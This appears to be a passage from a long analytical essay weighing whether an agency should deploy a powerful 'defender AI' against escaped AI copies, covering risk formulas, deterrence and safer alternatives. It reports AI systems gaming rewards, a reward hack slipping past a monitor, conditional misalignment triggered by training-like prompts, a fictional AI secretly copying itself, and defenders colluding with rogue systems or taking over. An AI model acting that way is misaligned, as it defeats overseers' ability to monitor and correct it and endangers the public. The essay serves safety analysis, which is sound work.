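In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) re-examined the model trained on insecure code requested for teaching. A version based on GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers worded the questions like the teaching requests in its training, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, for instance, it replied that women belong in the kitchen. A version based on GPT-4o stayed at 0.3%, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally.

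Other remedies had the same weakness. Models trained on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations looked well aligned in standard tests. But when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Training on 10,000 good examples afterwards worked much better, reducing GPT-4o's rate to 0.41%. With inoculation prompting, even an innocent instruction can bring the behaviour back. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), telling the model that it writes secure code did so to some degree.

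One of these experiments is fairly close to training a defender to use decoys. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to be truthful and helpful about everything else. When they kept that instruction and asked questions that weren't trivia, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had learned from another model's lies and 11.6% if it had learned from its own. The model trained on its own lies behaved well under the other instructions they tried. Learning from its own answers is more like the reinforcement learning an agency would use in a cyber range, so the lower figure is probably more relevant. Including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the problem but did not remove it.

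For an ordinary chatbot, a frame that fails only on prompts resembling its training may be good enough, because such prompts may be rare. But a defender AI would receive them on every mission, because its orders would describe an authorised operation against a hostile system, just as its training exercises had. It would also have its widest access during these missions. If the misalignment came back only under those conditions, testing the AI in ordinary conversation would not reveal it.

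Prompts that describe harmful acts as permitted can also confuse the people and programs that check for misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested its monitoring of Mythos Preview's training, one reward hack went unflagged because an inoculation prompt had described it as permissible. A monitor that reads "this break-in is authorised" in every exercise might similarly fail to flag an unauthorised break-in.

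The experiments differ greatly from training a defender AI. They trained models on insecure code, rigged programming tests and false trivia, and measured mostly what the models wrote in conversations and simulated offices. None of them trained a model to break into well-defended networks or trick an opponent that fights back, and then tested how it treated its own operators. Telling a defender during training that its attacks are authorised might also prevent misalignment better than telling a reward hacker that cheating is acceptable, because it would be true. Attacks in a cyber range really are authorised, whereas developers don't want the reward hacker to cheat.

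The agency could test this before it builds anything powerful. It could train two small models to attack, one with the frame and one without it, then compare how they treat their overseers when given ordinary questions and when given orders that read like a real mission. Good intentions would help here, because an agency that cares about the answer is more likely to run the test and to hold back its defender if the result is bad.

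## Comparing the defender's risk with the risk it is meant to reduce

If the agency tests its defender AI, dislikes the result and holds the system back, the rogue copies are still at large. Karnofsky names the two dangers in his scenario about the AI company Magma. Action risk is the chance that Magma deploys a powerful system with the wrong goals, which then takes control from humanity. Inaction risk is the chance that Magma avoids this by not building such a powerful system, and a less careful developer causes the same catastrophe.

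Magma probably has six months to two years before anyone else can deploy a comparable system, and Karnofsky wants it to use that time to reduce action risk. He treats gambling on a system that may be misaligned as a last resort, for cases where others are about to deploy something worse. He also warns that whoever makes the decision may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

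A similar argument now appears in Anthropic's policy. The company used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, it argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters, and that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe". Karnofsky led the work on this version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he predicted that careless rivals would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

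Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it lets the company keep building AI. The forum post *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* suggests that leading laboratories could instead agree to deploy the most aligned AI together, whoever built it. That would reduce the pressure to deploy first, but the laboratories would need a reliable way to compare alignment, and the agreement would not include a hostile state or an escaped copy of an AI.

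### A formula for the choice

A simple formula can compare the two risks. It uses four quantities:

- r is the chance that somebody else's AI takes over if there is no defender.
- e is the share of that risk the defender removes.
- m is the chance that the defender is misaligned.
- s is the chance that a misaligned defender takes over.

The defender itself takes over with probability m·s, the two-factor formula from the previous section. If it doesn't, the remaining outside risk is r·(1 − e). The total risk with a defender is therefore

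m·s + (1 − m·s)·r·(1 − e).

Suppose the outside risk (r) is 10% and the defender would cut it by 50% (e). Suppose also that the defender has a 10% chance of being misaligned (m) and, if it is, a 30% chance of taking over (s). The defender then takes over in 3% of cases. In the other 97%, the outside risk is 5%, which adds 4.85 percentage points. The total risk is 7.85%, which is lower than the 10% risk without the defender, so the agency should deploy it.

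| | Share of outside risk removed (e) | Chance that a misaligned defender takes over (s) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defender | None | None | 10% |
| Defender with limited powers | 50% | 30% | 7.85% |
| Defender with wider powers that don't help it defend | 50% | 70% | 11.65% |
| Defender with wider powers that do help | 80% | 70% | 8.86% |

Deployment helps whenever m·s is less than r·e / (1 − r·(1 − e)). When the outside risk is small, this limit is close to r·e, so deployment helps roughly when the defender is more likely to prevent a takeover than to take over itself. With r at 10% and e at 50%, the exact limit is about 5.3%.

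The defender in the last row of the table is better than no defender, but the defender with limited powers is better still. An agency that compares its most powerful design only with doing nothing could approve that design and miss a safer one.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the outside risk of 10% is spread evenly over five years, and another year of alignment work would halve m to 5%. With s at 70% and e at 50%, deploying today gives a total risk of 11.65%, while deploying in a year gives about 9.3%. But if eight of the ten percentage points came in the first year, waiting would give about 12.2%. Deploying today would then be better than waiting, though never deploying would be better than either, at 10%.

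These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure r, because no AI has taken over and the systems that might do so don't exist yet. Nobody can measure m either, since a misaligned defender might behave well in every test. The agency can learn something about e and s from exercises, but only against the opponents and safeguards it can build. People can therefore agree about the defender and still disagree about deploying it. If m·s is 3% and e is 50%, someone who puts r at 1% will think the defender more than triples the risk, while someone who puts r at 20% will think it removes over a third of it.

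### Why the deployer may judge badly

Karnofsky's warning about bias matters because a fairly small error can reverse the answer. Suppose the agency believes the outside risk is 10% when it is really 5%. It thinks its limited defender will reduce the total risk to 7.85%, but the defender will actually raise it from 5% to 5.4%. Overestimating the outside threat was also the mistake McMahon and Slantchev considered most dangerous for a ruler with an army.

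Even a developer that estimates the risk accurately may deploy a system that is too dangerous for society if it gets most of the benefit and shares the danger with everyone else. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this problem the "dangerous valley". A developer won't deploy a very badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. A very well aligned system is mostly safe to deploy. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to profit from it but too dangerous for society. An improvement in alignment can therefore make a catastrophe more likely, because the developer may then decide to deploy.

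Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could license risky systems, since a government's interests may be closer to society's than a company's are. Licensing helps less when a government is deploying the defender. That government would gain security and influence over its rivals, while people in every country would bear the risk of a takeover, and no licensing body has authority over it.

Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the first atomic bomb, set a limit of about three in a million for the chance that the bomb would destroy the world. They fear that officials racing a rival state might instead tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI. The formula can also allow a risk that high if officials treat a rival's victory as no better than an AI takeover. They might then put r at 50%, and with e at 50% they would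 accept any defender whose chance of taking over was below one in three.

A defender could also make people careless. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can create a false sense of security, leading others to skip precautions they would otherwise take. If governments stopped monitoring dangerous projects because they trusted the defender, r would rise. With the limited defender in the table, the benefit would disappear once r reached about 14.4%.

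### When the defender and the threat share a flaw

The defender's misalignment and the outside threat may be correlated, though the formula treats them as independent. Developers may have trained the defender in much the same way as the systems it fights, and it could even come from the same base model as the escaped copy. A training flaw that gives one harmful goals could easily do the same to the other.

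Suppose there is a 10% chance that current training methods have such a flaw. If they do, the defender is misaligned and the outside risk is 55%. If they don't, the defender has the right goals and the outside risk is 5%. On average, r and m are both still 10%. Suppose also that a misaligned defender does nothing about other AI systems, perhaps because it has made a deal with them. With s at 30% and e at 50%, the total risk is 9.1% instead of 7.85%. The defender's benefit falls by more than half, because it now reduces the outside risk only when that risk is already low.

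The result depends on how the misaligned defender treats the other systems. If it kept fighting them as well as an aligned defender would, the total risk would be about 7.2%, slightly lower than when the flaws were independent. The risk would be lower because some of the defender's takeovers would happen in cases where another AI would have taken over anyway. The agency should therefore be especially worried about a defender that ignores or helps systems like itself.

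*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) proposes limiting such collusion by guarding or cutting the communication lines between AI systems, or by finding ways to develop systems that can't collude. Restricting communication would be hard with a defender that has to enter machines controlled by rogue copies. The agency could also build its defender on a different developer's model. This should make shared flaws less likely, but it wouldn't rule them out, because developers use similar methods and much of the same data.

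### When several countries deploy defenders

The calculation so far also assumes a single defender. Suppose several countries each deploy one like the limited defender in the table, and each halves the outside risk left by the others. The total risk is 7.85% with one defender, 8.3% with two and 14.4% with five. The first defender removes five percentage points of outside risk, while the fifth removes about a third of a point and adds nearly as much takeover risk as the first. The total would be lower if the defenders could stop each other's takeover attempts, which is one reason a country might want its own.

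Each country may still think it is acting sensibly. If four foreign defenders each have a 3% chance of taking over, the chance that at least one does is about 11.5%. The fifth country sees this as outside risk, so its own defender looks more worthwhile than if the others had built none. Hendrycks and colleagues compare several powers taking such gambles to "global Russian roulette".

### How rivals might react

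In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give its owner dominance through AI. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state could start with espionage and cyberattacks, and might eventually bomb a data centre. They argue that this threat, if credible, should discourage states from seeking dominance.

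A defender AI might provoke the same response even if the country that built it only wanted protection. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss advanced missile defence as a defensive superweapon. A country that could shoot down every incoming missile could attack others without fearing retaliation, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Similarly, a defender that could disable any hostile AI would leave rivals unable to rely on their own AI systems in a war. A promise to use it only against rogue copies might not reassure them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say that Russia would not believe itself safer because of American assurances that a superintelligence was for peaceful use.

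They recommend that states not protect AI projects from sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state provides such protection anyway and refuses to be transparent or negotiate, they think others will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. This advice would be awkward for the agency, because a defender AI that guards its country's data centres against rogue AI would also guard them against foreign saboteurs. The agency could offer inspections to reassure rivals, though inspectors might learn enough to defeat the defender.

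Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace:

- **States may misread each other.** In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which the United States mistakes for a rush towards superintelligence. Each side might then attack first because it expects the other to do so.
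- **Sabotage may not deter.** Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue.
- **States may not respond as expected.** Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, disputes the analogy with nuclear deterrence. He and Oscar Delaney also question whether one state could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart.
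- **The arrangement may be unstable.** *The Jackpot Jinx or why Superintelligence Strategy is wrong* argues that it has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no state could do better by changing only its own strategy.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that misreadings and surprise breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals. They want states to discuss in advance what would trigger sabotage, and to start with milder measures that signal concern. Even a state determined to continue would have to divert money from research to protection. They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage works by stopping a project and doesn't require the victim to know who did it. They answer that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming if AI systems design their own successors.

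The reply about races in general is reasonable, but it doesn't help the agency much. Rivals could also misread a defender that searches foreign servers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. If deploying it led them to rush out more dangerous systems, r would rise, and the 14.4% limit would apply here too. The formula doesn't include the risk of a war between states that involves no AI takeover, so the agency would have to add that separately.

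Researchers at RAND have proposed less confrontational policies. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose preparing the United States to withstand whatever advanced AI brings, without trying to win the race or slow it. A rival would have less reason to fear resilience than a system that enters its computers. But Frelinger and Mueller also want capabilities for countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and some of those could look offensive.

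### Whether existing models make the mission irrelevant

One possible objection is that the dangerous capabilities already exist. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became good at hacking without any special training for it, and the systems that beat champion debaters were general-purpose models. On this view, giving such a model a defensive mission adds little danger.

The objection is largely right about capability. Any risk that general models already pose belongs in r, and the agency should count only the risk the defender adds against it. But the mission also gives the defender access and authority. An office assistant and a defender could run on the same model and have the same 10% chance of being misaligned. If the assistant could take over in 1% of those cases and the defender in 30%, m·s would be 0.1% for the assistant and 3% for the defender. Nearly all of the defender's risk would then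 come from how the agency deployed it. Training for the mission could also raise m.

The same objection also counts against the defender's benefits. Barten and Martin note that cyber security, biosecurity and other defensive fields already have experts, who will use AI wherever they find it helpful. If hospitals and cloud companies are already patching their systems with general models, r is lower and a special defender has less risk left to remove.

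### Whether the defender could win

A defender that can't stop a takeover adds risk without removing any. If e is zero in the example with limited powers, the total risk rises from 10% to 12.7%. How serious this objection is depends on why the defender fails. A defender too weak to stop a takeover may also be too weak to carry one out, in which case s would be small. The objection is more serious if attacking is easier than defending. Even a capable defender would then remove little of the outside risk, and a misaligned one would have the attacker's advantage.

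Barten and Martin mainly analyse this offence-defence balance, asking whether defensive AI that does what its operators intend could stop "takeover-level" AI. They estimate that attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in cyber operations, and that the balance in persuasion, physical security and economic competition is unclear or depends on the circumstances. They call these estimates speculative and used AI to help write parts of the analysis, so the individual ratings deserve little weight.

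Barten and Martin's argument about combining defences is more useful. They favour a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's holes. An attacker that has to get through five independent layers, each of which stops it 90% of the time, succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. But if the attacker has five separate routes to a takeover, such as a cyberattack or an engineered virus, and each route has only one defence that works 90% of the time, it has a 41% chance of succeeding by at least one of them. Under what Barten and Martin call the single domain theorem, the whole defence fails if attackers can win in one domain that is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition. It is harder to establish whether any one domain is enough, and they say it is unclear how strong an AI would need to be.

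Barten and Martin illustrate the layers with LogiCore-7, an imaginary logistics AI that passes its alignment tests and then secretly hides copies of itself. Security software detects odd network traffic, a separate monitoring system detects unusual use of computing power, and people isolate the AI in time. The story shows how the layers could work together, but it isn't evidence that they would, because Barten and Martin chose what each layer detects.

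They also argue that the law gives attackers an advantage. A rogue AI can break into data centres, rob bank accounts and pay helpers with the stolen money. A defender under human control has to obey the law, or its operators will be liable. What it may do depends on the kind of organisation it resembles:

| Legal form | Where it may act | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | On its clients' systems | It has few legal options on anyone else's servers |
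| Police | In its own country | It can act only once somebody has broken the law |
| Army | Abroad, under the laws of war | It normally can't act against its own citizens, and rivals may treat its actions as war |
| Security service | At home or abroad, in secret | Discovery could start a conflict |
| Sovereign | Wherever the constitution allows | It needs political acceptance, because it has taken over the functions of the state |

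A rogue AI that gained power through legal persuasion could defeat a police defender without giving the defender grounds to act. The owner of a dangerous AI may also refuse to let anyone stop it, because they don't believe it is a threat or because they want it to take over. Governments could loosen the laws for defenders, but Barten and Martin warn that looser laws could also threaten citizens. Operating legally does give the defender some advantages, including public trust, money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities.

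These limits constrain an aligned defender much more than a misaligned one. They reduce e because a defender that obeys the law has to leave some rogue copies alone. But they reduce s only if people enforce them by withholding access, since a misaligned defender could ignore any law it was physically able to break.

Barten and Martin conclude that the balance "remains uncertain". In a comment on their post, Seth Herd argues that such defences could work against roughly human-level AI but would fail against a superintelligence that could invent strategies no human had thought of. He expects them to add months or years of safety. That could still be valuable, because the first dangerous systems may be beatable. Barten and Martin think an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might attack early despite a poor chance of success.

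If Herd is right, e will fall as attackers improve. Suppose six of the ten percentage points of outside risk come from weaker AI systems and four from superintelligent ones, and the defender removes 80% of the first risk and 5% of the second. It removes five points in total, so e is 50%, as in the first example. A few years later, the split might be two points and eight. The same defender, though worth deploying at first, would then remove only two points, and the total risk with it would be 10.8%, compared with 10% without it.

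## Defences that need fewer dangerous capabilities

Much defensive work needs only one or two of the five powers discussed so far (surveillance, cyber operations, persuasion, autonomous action and broad authority), and some needs none. The calculations above don't reflect this, because they treat the defender AI as one system with a fixed set of powers. If work that needs fewer powers provides enough defence, nobody has to build that dangerous system.

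### Software that is harder to break into

An escaped AI that copies itself onto hacked computers spreads much like a disease. Suppose each copy attacks 1,000 machines before somebody removes it, and 0.5% of machines have a flaw it can use. Each copy then produces an average of five more, and the outbreak grows. If better software cuts the vulnerable share to 0.05%, each copy produces an average of only 0.5 more, and the outbreak dies out.

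Patching flaws one at a time is slow, as Project Glasswing's backlog showed, so some engineers try to rule out whole classes of flaw. Programs in older languages such as C can read or overwrite memory they shouldn't, which often lets an attacker take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, mainly because its programmers had switched to memory-safe languages for new code. A memory error also caused the CrowdStrike outage, but a safer language might only have made the program stop, and a program that stops inside the kernel can still crash the machine.

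Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee. Programmers write a precise specification of what a program must do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. The 2009 proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, covered about 8,700 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in Windows, and took roughly 20 person-years of work.

AI could greatly reduce the work of proving that code meets its specification, and this is one of the safer jobs to give a system that nobody fully trusts. A simple program can check the proof, so a misaligned AI couldn't pass off flawed code as correct unless the specification had a gap. People would still have to write or review the specification.

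None of this would affect the copy in Finland, which is running on a server a student rented for it. Safer software also doesn't help when somebody talks an employee into handing over a password.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to extend this approach beyond software. His essay *d/acc* (2025) argues for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing defensive technologies faster than offensive ones without giving more power to a central authority. According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, he thinks an AI might take over through hacking, an engineered plague or the spread of mutual distrust, and he wants defences against each.

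Buterin favours decentralisation for a reason similar to the argument about defender AI. Where attacking is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-proclaimed protector who stays in charge permanently. He therefore wants technology that doesn't depend on "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge.

His main example is a pandemic in 2042. The day after scientists sequence the virus, a software update lets pocket devices test the air for it. Instructions for making a vaccine in any modern medical facility should follow within weeks. Most people rely on air filters, and 60% also wear a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. This is enough to end the outbreak.

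Such partial measures can be enough, as in this made-up example. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, filters halve that to 1.5, and 60% of people take precautions that cut their own transmission by 80%. Each infected person then infects about 0.8 others. In the tenth round of infection, 1,000 original cases would lead to about 80 new ones, compared with about 58,000 with filters alone.

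A defence like this needs hardly any of the five powers. It monitors the air, and it tests sewage for early warning of outbreaks. Buterin proposes using cryptography to keep individual readings private. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known takeover scenario, he also imagines wearable devices that make and inject treatments in real time. He concedes that his biological arguments don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things).

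Defensive acceleration also depends on telling defensive technology from offensive technology, which is easy with an air filter and much harder with AI. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that whether an AI system favours attack or defence depends mostly on how people develop, deploy and control it. They also think attackers often have an advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. Securing the internet takes more coordination than installing air filters in a city's schools, because millions of system owners have to act.

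Buterin suggests that if an AI hijacks someone's equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the equipment's owner or operator should be legally liable. This would give them a strong reason to secure their machines. Nobody could collect damages after an AI takeover, so the rule would have to influence owners through insurance and lawsuits over smaller disasters.

He says the most convincing criticism of his programme is that there may not be time for it. Some AI safety researchers expected human-level AI within about three years of his essay, and superintelligence three years after that. Replacing the world's old software and ventilation would probably take longer.

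### Services with narrow jobs

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes using a large collection of AI services instead of one general agent with lasting goals. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, and people can combine services to do almost anything a general agent could.

The agency might use one service to compare files with the missing weights, another to find suspicious links between payments, and a third to write patches. Each would start with no memory of earlier jobs, deliver its result and stop. The file-matching service would have no network tools, and the patch-writing service would have no access to payment records. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists similar limits that a developer can place on what an AI knows, what it can do and how far ahead it can plan.

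These limits make Carlsmith's time condition for power-seeking harder to meet. They also apply least privilege to the whole defence, so no single service would have the access that makes a misaligned defender so dangerous.

Even a system with a narrow job can be harmful. Corsi and colleagues note that AI that predicts protein shapes, which is narrow but very capable, could help people design harmful biological agents as well as treatments. A patching service built on a general coding model may also be able to write exploits, though it would have nowhere to use them.

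Connecting the services is the harder problem. Hunting an AI that keeps changing its methods is one long task, and either officers or software must decide what to do after each result. Leaving those decisions to officers keeps the human checks but limits the defence to human speed, while leaving them to software may mean the agency has rebuilt a general agent out of harmless parts. Bounded services therefore suit patching, analysis and routine checks much better than pursuing an intelligent opponent.

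### Predictors without goals of their own

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, leads a project to build AI that makes predictions but has no goals. Bengio and colleagues call it "Scientist AI" in their 2025 paper. One part would propose theories that could explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The system would have general intelligence but no means of acting on the world.

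The agency could use such a system as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they happen. When the defender proposes an action, the predictor estimates the chance that it violates the safety rules under at least one plausible interpretation, and the guardrail blocks the action if that chance is too high. This would help with a vague order such as "stop hostile AI", because the guardrail would block an attack on the auditors' AI if any reasonable interpretation of the rules protected that AI.

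*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that the predictor would be safe. The training data would record that a person wrote a sentence, without treating it as true. The predictor would then learn to explain people's goals and lies instead of imitating them. Its training would also never reward it for the effects of its predictions on the world, so it would have no incentive to make a particular future happen.

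They derive an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because a predictor could enable a complicated harm only by consistently underestimating danger across many questions. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

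Nobody has measured either number. The paper also gives requirements for converting raw text into suitable training records, but not a finished method. Its guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, hostile queries, agents built around the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. An agency would face most of these problems, because its guardrail would be part of an agent and would have to read material written by the AI it is hunting.

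The guardrail's rule could also become weaker during an attack, because it compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it does nothing. An action that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 3% roughly triples the odds, so a strict guardrail blocks it. During an attack, an action that raises the chance from 50% to 60% increases the odds by only half. The same guardrail might allow it, although it adds 10 percentage points of risk rather than 2. The agency would need a separate limit on the added risk.

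*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a deployment system that lets an agent install a software patch only if the predicted risks are below set limits. The paper treats the predictor as one part of a wider safety system that still needs its own checks.

Experiments on a simpler kind of predictive guardrail show why those checks matter. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had ordinary language models predict the consequences of an agent's actions. In the strictest version, the agent had to revise any action the guardrail flagged as too risky. The table compares agents under this guardrail with agents given no predictions.

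| Model | Safety score on digital office work (out of 100) | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer at digital work but only one of them safer at simulated household tasks. It also used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) for the digital work and three times as many for the household tasks. Its predictions were considerably worse further into the future. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained, so the agents can't have been relying only on the predictions' content.

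The results come from ordinary language models, so they don't refute Bengio's design, which is meant to fix the way such models learn. But even a perfect predictor would help only if the rest of the system used its predictions properly. The models' poor long-range predictions are a particular concern for defence, because a defender's actions may cause harm weeks later.

A predictor doesn't need to act autonomously, persuade people or hold authority. But it would still need surveillance data to estimate where a copy is, and it would have to understand hacking to judge whether an attack would work. If an agency repeatedly asked it which action was most likely to succeed, and then took that action, the agency would turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent this.

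In their 2025 paper, they also concede that humanity may need a safe, superintelligent agent to defend itself against a rogue one, because regulations and treaties can't remove the danger entirely. They would use the Scientist AI to find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely, so their proposal is partly a safer way to design a powerful defender as well as a way to avoid one.

### Dividing authority

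The agency could require several systems to agree before any of them acts, instead of limiting what each one can do. Suppose a break-in needs the approval of three AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned in a way that makes it approve harmful break-ins. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all three are misaligned in this way is only 0.1%. But suppose half of each system's risk comes from a flaw in shared training methods, which has a 5% chance of affecting all three at once. The chance that all three are misaligned is then about 5%, fifty times higher. Testing each system separately would not reveal this increase, because each one's own risk is still 10%.

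Using several copies of one model would be even worse. Bengio and colleagues suggest having one Scientist AI guard another, but they also design the system to always give the same answer to the same question. A second copy is therefore useful only if it answers a different question, such as whether releasing the first copy's answer would cause harm.

Similar systems might also cooperate. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of supposedly isolated agents worked together. This is only indirect evidence about a panel of AI overseers, because the agents all had the same kind of task and nobody had assigned them to check each other. Drexler is more optimistic, and argues that developers can make collusion difficult by giving systems different designs, training and tasks, and by restricting communication between them.

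Giving some of the jobs to human institutions helps because they don't share an AI's training flaws. The agency might let one AI search for copies and another recommend responses, while the cloud company controls the tool that isolates a machine and a court authorises any break-in. An AI that took over one of these jobs still wouldn't control the others. A court and a cloud company also have no weapons to use against each other, unlike the rival forces some rulers maintain to counterbalance their armies.

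Dividing authority would slow the agency down and make it miss opportunities. If each of three independent approvers wrongly rejects 10% of legitimate operations, all three will approve only 73% of them. Dividing authority protects against a misaligned part, but the organisation as a whole keeps all its powers, and people who control all the parts could still agree to misuse them.

### Which tasks need which powers

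The table lists what an AI would need for each task if people did the rest.

| Task | Surveillance | Cyber operations | Persuasion | Acting without approval | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write verified code | None | None | None | None | None |
| Patch existing software | None | Finding flaws | None | None | None, if a person approves each patch |
| Slow an engineered disease | Air and sewage | None | None, if officials explain the measures | None | None |
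| Check cloud storage for the missing weights | Yes-or-no answers | None | None | None | To query companies that agree |
| Isolate a copy on a cooperating company's server | The company's own records | None | None | Yes, if copies spread fast | One reversible action |
| Remove copies from hacked computers at home | Broad | Entering other people's machines | None, if officials contact the owners | Some | Whatever a court allows |
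| Stop an escaped system abroad without local help | Broad | Breaking into machines that an opponent defends | None, if diplomats do the talking | Yes, especially if the connection fails | Broad, across borders |

The agency could do everything in the first five rows without an AI that breaks into other people's machines or persuades anyone. The last row requires four of the five powers at nearly full strength, and a single system would probably do it best. So the strong version of the argument depends mostly on whether a society needs to do what is in the last row.

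### The dispute over weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thinks it can't. In the version of his list published by MIRI, the institute he helped found, he calls the problem he illustrates with the sponge "safe-but-useless". Verified code and air filters clearly have this problem, because they don't stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

He also argues that developers can safely teach an AI a skill if it can practise millions of times and its failures do little harm. But nobody knows of a skill that an AI could learn this way and then use to stop every other project. An AI meant to burn the world's GPUs can't fail a thousand times first, because people would notice. It would have to act far outside its training, and its good behaviour would have to carry over there.

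In response, some writers have proposed a weak pivotal act in which an isolated AI writes a textbook on alignment and human experts check it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and an AI might become very good at mathematics before it becomes very good at deceiving people. Sceptics reply that a textbook on building safe AI has to deal with hacking and deception, so its author would need to understand both. Bengio's plan to use a predictor for safety research is a more developed version of the same idea. In both cases, it is unclear how much of the AI's work experts could check.

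Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if success means that nobody can ever build a catastrophic AI. Hardening aims instead to let society survive when somebody does. He would probably reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI could find a route nobody had defended, such as new technology that doesn't depend on human infrastructure. That objection is serious if the attacker is superintelligent, but much weaker if it resembles the copies in the example, which need rented servers and a student's help.

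Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 research agenda without requiring a pivotal act. They say defensive technology would have to work in every relevant domain, which they call "a very strong requirement". They expect some technologies, such as biological weapons, to be far easier to use than to defend against, though they present no new evidence for this. Threats of retaliation won't deter suicidal terrorists, so a defence has to stop each attack. Barnett and Scher grant that defensive technology might avoid some risks and that controls on the supply of dangerous materials would help, though such controls would need much more government involvement.

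### Many partial measures

Other critics think the search for a pivotal act wrongly divides AI systems into those strong enough to perform one and those too weak to matter, when power comes in degrees. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by improving many parts of it and adding layers that keep a failure from spreading, rather than through a single intervention. On this view, AI safety will also come from many changes, including commercial pressure on developers to build systems that do what customers want.

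Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a long list of helpful measures may still leave the world in danger. They also give little weight to the fact that no one has carried out a pivotal act before, because there has never been a technology like AI.

A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 50 years is only 36%. If new defences instead cut the yearly risk by a fifth each year, from 2% to 1.6%, then to 1.28%, and so on, the chance of avoiding one stays above 90%, however long the period. No single measure has to end the danger, as long as the risk keeps falling.

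Barnett and Scher doubt that it would, because they don't expect defence to keep outpacing attack in every domain. The critics are right that, in principle, nobody needs one decisive act. Whether partial measures can keep up as AI improves is an empirical question, and experience with present systems can't settle it.

### Limits on development

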